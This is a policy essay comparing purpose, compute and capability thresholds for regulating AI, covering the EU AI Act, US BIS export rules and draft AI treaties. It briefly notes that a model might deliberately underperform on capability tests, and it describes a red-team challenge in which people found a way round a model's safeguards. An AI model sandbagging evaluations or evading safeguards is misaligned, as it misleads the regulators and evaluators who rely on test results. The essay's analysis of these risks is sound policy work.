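The approach that most directly targets what the laws are trying to prevent would be to regulate models that pass a test of dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with a pathogen. The rule would apply however the developer built the model, so distillation and efficient training would no longer be ways around it.

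But a developer can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. Heim and Koessler add that it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Small changes in a test's wording can alter the results, and a company might choose favourable tests or train its model to do badly on them. The model might also underperform deliberately. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for the power to pause AI development, rejects tests as the main threshold because they cannot account for every risk.

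If a law had applied to any model scoring above 90 per cent on those puzzle games, Astra would have been exempt with the Standard setup and covered with the Provider Adapter. A legislator would have to specify the software as well as the test, and developers would keep improving the software. Testing with the best available setup is safer, but it costs more, and the developer may know better than the regulator which setup is best.

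Some companies use a compromise called *effective compute*, which adjusts training compute for better methods. If methods become 3x more efficient each year, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP after two years of progress would count as 1.8 × 10^26. At 6x a year, it would count as 7.2 × 10^26. This adjustment would stop the threshold from becoming too lenient, but it depends on the rate of efficiency gains, which nobody has measured well. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using effective compute.

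*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute and capability thresholds serve different purposes and cannot replace each other. A law could combine them by requiring basic tests of any model that passes a fairly low compute threshold, comes from a developer that spends heavily, or is distilled from a covered model. That would catch most of the general-purpose models described above. It would probably still miss a specialised pathogen-design model from a university laboratory, which might need little compute, come from a developer with a small budget, and not be distilled from a covered model. To cover that model, a law would have to specify the type of tool or its training data.

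## Purpose tests for general-purpose AI in law and proposed treaties

A law could also cover a small pathogen-design model according to its purpose, as the weapons conventions do with chemicals. The European Commission tried a purpose test for AI in general in April 2021, when it proposed an AI Act that classified systems by their "intended purpose". General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly, and legislators wrote separate rules for them before adopting the Act in 2024.

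### "Intended purpose" in the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as the provider described it in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. An annex listed high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, assessing students and deciding who gets credit. A company that sold software for ranking job applicants would have had to manage the software's risks, document it and allow for human oversight, but it would have had almost no duties for similar software that ranked films.

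This works for software that does one job, but developers do not sell large language models for a single use such as ranking job applicants. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have begun when another company built a recruitment tool on the model, and would have fallen mainly on that company, which had not chosen the training data and probably could not fix the model. In November 2021 the Council's Slovenian presidency circulated a draft that accepted this result. Under that draft, supplying a general-purpose system did not by itself bring the system under the Act. ChatGPT's release a year later made that position hard to defend. The final Act gives general-purpose models duties of their own, which do not depend on an intended purpose.

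Purpose still determines which AI systems count as high-risk. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. Providers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the use they advertise.

A purpose test makes a weapons ban wider but can make product law narrower. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a toxic chemical unless the holder has a permitted purpose, and nobody has to believe the holder's account of that purpose. Labelling a flask of nerve agent "for drug discovery" does not prove that its purpose is permitted. The AI Act's high-risk rules impose few duties unless a system's purpose is on the list, and the provider writes the description of that purpose. A firm that sells a protein-design model "for drug discovery" has therefore largely classified its own product.

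The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army trains a model solely to design nerve agents, that purpose exempts the model from the Act but makes the project a violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Legislators would struggle to copy the weapons method in full by banning every AI model that lacks a permitted purpose. The general purpose criterion also compares the type and quantity of a chemical with its stated use, and AI models have no good equivalent. Ten tonnes of a toxin is too much for vaccine research, but one copy of a model's weights is enough for any number of lawful or unlawful users. An inspector could check whether a developer used more compute than its stated purpose needed. This would catch a company that claimed to have used 10^26 FLOP on a model for sorting emails, but almost any amount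 of compute is plausible for a general-purpose model.

### Export controls on end use

American export law already applies a purpose test to AI training, and the test depends on what the supplier knows, not on the purpose the developer states. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which sensitive goods need an export licence. Many of its controls list specific goods, but its "catch-all" controls depend on end use, meaning what the buyer will do with the item. An item that normally needs no licence can need one if the exporter knows it is going to a weapons programme.

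In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) explained how the catch-all controls may apply to the advanced chips used to train AI models. The controls can apply when a supplier knows that the chips will train a model for a party headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement covers exports, transfers of chips already abroad, and support from Americans for the training itself.

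Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it if somebody deliberately avoids the facts. If a foreign cloud company orders 5,000 chips and its only large customer works for military intelligence in an embargoed country, the exporter cannot protect itself by not asking who the customer is, because BIS forbids suppliers to "self-blind". BIS can also restrict a foreign company's access to American goods by putting it on the Entity List for supporting such training, even if nobody has broken the export rules.

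The statement sets no minimum amount of compute, so it could apply to a pathogen-design model too small to meet any compute threshold, but only if its developer trains it on advanced chips and a supplier knows its purpose. Suppliers will often not know, because a weapons programme has a strong reason to lie to them.

As Mondaq points out, the statement is guidance and not a regulation, but it can give exporters the knowledge that triggers a licence requirement. The law firm Miller & Chevalier warned that the statement put cloud providers on notice, which might make it easier for BIS to argue that they should have known. BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the statement, but in November 2026 it added a binding rule that relies much less on purpose.

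#### The November 2026 rule

The new rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries, according to BIS's announcement (2026). It took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from the restricted countries more than a set amount of computing capacity. A company counts as coming from one of these countries if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters there.

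The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40 per cent of their top speed, these chips would take about 39 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. A customer just below the limit could train a fairly large model without triggering this rule. The older catch-all controls would still apply if the supplier knew that the model was for weapons.

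Under the 2026 rule, a supplier has to find out who the customer is and how much capacity it gets, but not what it is training. Ownership records and chip counts are much easier to check than intentions. The rule also applies after delivery, so a data centre that later starts serving a restricted customer needs permission then. Operators who already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so purpose could presumably matter at that stage.

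The Vanguard USA reports a purpose-based exemption from the licence requirement for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops use to suggest products. This exemption has the same weakness as intended purpose in EU law, since a customer could rent 2,000 chips to recommend videos and then use them to train something else.

The rule's legal basis is open to question. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

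The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of controls from January 2025 that BIS had never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this removed a control on exporting model weights. Chip controls can make it harder for a weapons programme to train a model, but they do little to stop it from copying a finished one.

### What proposed AI treaties would ban

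Several researchers have drafted treaties that would limit AI development itself. They worry more about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, than about chemical or biological weapons. But like the drafters of the weapons conventions, they have to work out how to ban something that nobody has built yet.

#### The 2023 compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and regulating those above 10^21. Miotti calls these thresholds imperfect proxies and expects states to lower them as training methods improve. The draft treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they take. This second ban would still apply if the technology changed, but the draft has no test for when a system has reached human level, so in practice states would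 depend on the compute thresholds.

States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, and an international agency would adjust them. But the draft only obliges states to negotiate the agency's creation, so it would not exist at first. Until the agency exists, states could discuss a change at the yearly conference, but the draft has no procedure for adopting one. The draft also has no amendment article, so under the default rules of the Vienna Convention, an amendment would bind only the states that accepted it, and different countries could end up with different limits.

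A more basic flaw is that Miotti's definition of FLOP includes only 32-bit operations, while developers now do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. Read literally, the cap would not cover most of that training, much as the 1899 ban on gas projectiles did not cover gas released from cylinders.

#### MIRI's 2025 draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a longer draft in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft avoids the problem with number formats by counting operations in two ways and using the higher total.

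Article I of the draft treaty forbids states to develop superintelligence "by any means", which resembles the Biological Weapons Convention's wording on toxins. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A compute threshold thus replaces proof of purpose. The AI Act also uses compute as evidence, but unlike this clause, it lets a developer argue against the presumption.

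The draft again sets its main limit at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and bans training above it. Many models had already passed that level, so the draft separately bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on older models. New training above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. Technology-based definitions usually fail to cover techniques that nobody has thought of, but under this draft such techniques are forbidden until officials add them to the list. Officials can also allow larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

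Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by capability but, like the EU's legislators, chose training compute, which developers can estimate in advance. They also accept an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and that a single invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2. To keep their thresholds current, they would restrict much of the research that makes training more efficient, which is a very severe restriction for that purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention, by comparison, has stayed up to date for half a century without banning research.

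The draft's revision procedure is fast. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could change a compute threshold immediately, whereas adding the Novichok agents to the chemical schedules took almost 20 months. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Those two could also amend the whole agreement without ratification by any other state. Other states could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. This procedure might keep the rules current, but it is hard to see why India or France would accept it.

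#### Deciding when to relax the limits

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper, considers the opposite problem of when states should raise a compute limit. Finke surveyed earlier treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention, and found that none specifies the conditions under which its goal would be achieved and the treaty would end. That is unsurprising for biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe, but states that gave up valuable AI development would want to know when they could resume it.

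Finke finds that conditions that track the risk accurately tend to be hard to verify. Everyone can agree that five years have passed, but that is not evidence that AI has become safer. Progress in safety research would be much better evidence, but states would argue about how much was enough. Finke therefore recommends imposing the limit for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

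A government eager to resume development could exploit this plan by rejecting every condition and waiting for the agreement to expire. The weapons conventions do not expire, so their bans remain in place even if a state blocks new measures.

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the main duties | 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, or human-level AI | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, or superintelligence | A compute limit, not specified |
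| Who revises the limits | A future agency | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | The parties, on a new organisation's proposal |
| Scheduled review | Every year | Every three years | After five years |
| Notice to withdraw | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |

The four months come from Finke's estimate of how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a large data centre, because members would want time to respond. In Scher and colleagues' proposal, the 12 months would instead be for removing or disabling the departing country's large chip clusters.

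#### Red lines based on capability

A treaty could also ban AI systems that have particular dangerous abilities. Such bans are usually called red lines. In a March 2024 statement from Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed several, including that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. This red line is closer to the concerns of the weapons conventions than any compute threshold, and it would apply to a small biological model as well as a large chatbot.

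The word "substantially" is difficult to apply because a treaty would have to specify who gets the help, what they could have done without it, and how much improvement is too much. Finke thinks capability limits are possible in principle, but notes that nobody has yet specified capability levels in a way that a determined developer could not get around. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a plan with a still looser trigger, under which only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk. Two governments could sign that text and still disagree about which models it covers.

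Governments do not appear to have chosen among these designs. Neither the 2026 US-China dialogue on AI nor the 2026 White House accord with AI companies seems to define its scope by purpose, compute or tested capability.

### Choosing between purpose, compute and capability

| The rule depends on | When technology changes | What an inspector checks | How a developer might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
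| Purpose | Still applies | Plans, staff, customers and training data | By claiming a lawful purpose |
| Training compute | Needs a new number | Chips, running time and training records | By training a smaller model |
| Tested capability | Needs new tests | The finished model | By underperforming in the test |

The Soviet Union's secret germ-weapons programme, Biopreparat, shows that a purpose test can fail badly without inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reports that the programme ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. The Biological Weapons Convention plainly prohibited it, but other countries learned its true scale only after two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. A project to train a weapons-design model could have an ordinary office and a few dozen staff, and so far fewer potential defectors.

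Compute is easier to check because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which take up space and use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but finding one with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. They would require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100s, because they calculate that 16 would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A specialised biological model might need far less compute than that, so the rule is easier to verify for large general-purpose models than for models that more closely resemble dedicated weapons tools.

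Someone also has to update a numerical limit. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, changes its lists only by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia, a member, has impeded updates since it invaded Ukraine, and that other governments have had to write their own controls. A compute treaty with the same voting rule could be left with its first threshold while models trained with less compute than that kept improving.

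Capability tests come closest to measuring the harm itself, but the result depends on who does the testing and for how long. Finke describes an AI system that testers spent 3,000 hours trying to trick into producing harmful content. None of them found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found such a method within five days. The experiment tested the model's safeguards rather than its knowledge, but an inspector looking for hidden abilities would also struggle to know when to stop.

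A purpose test would be most useful for specialised weapons models, where compute thresholds and capability tests are weakest. A protocol to either weapons convention could forbid states to train or keep a model for designing banned agents, and require them to criminalise the same conduct by companies and individuals. This would close the gap that lets a government destroy a pathogen but keep the model that designed it. A general-purpose language model would fall outside the ban because its developer has a peaceful purpose, so regulators would still need the other two methods for it. The protocol's drafters would also have to decide how much weapons design to permit for defence, a question the biological convention has left open since 1972.
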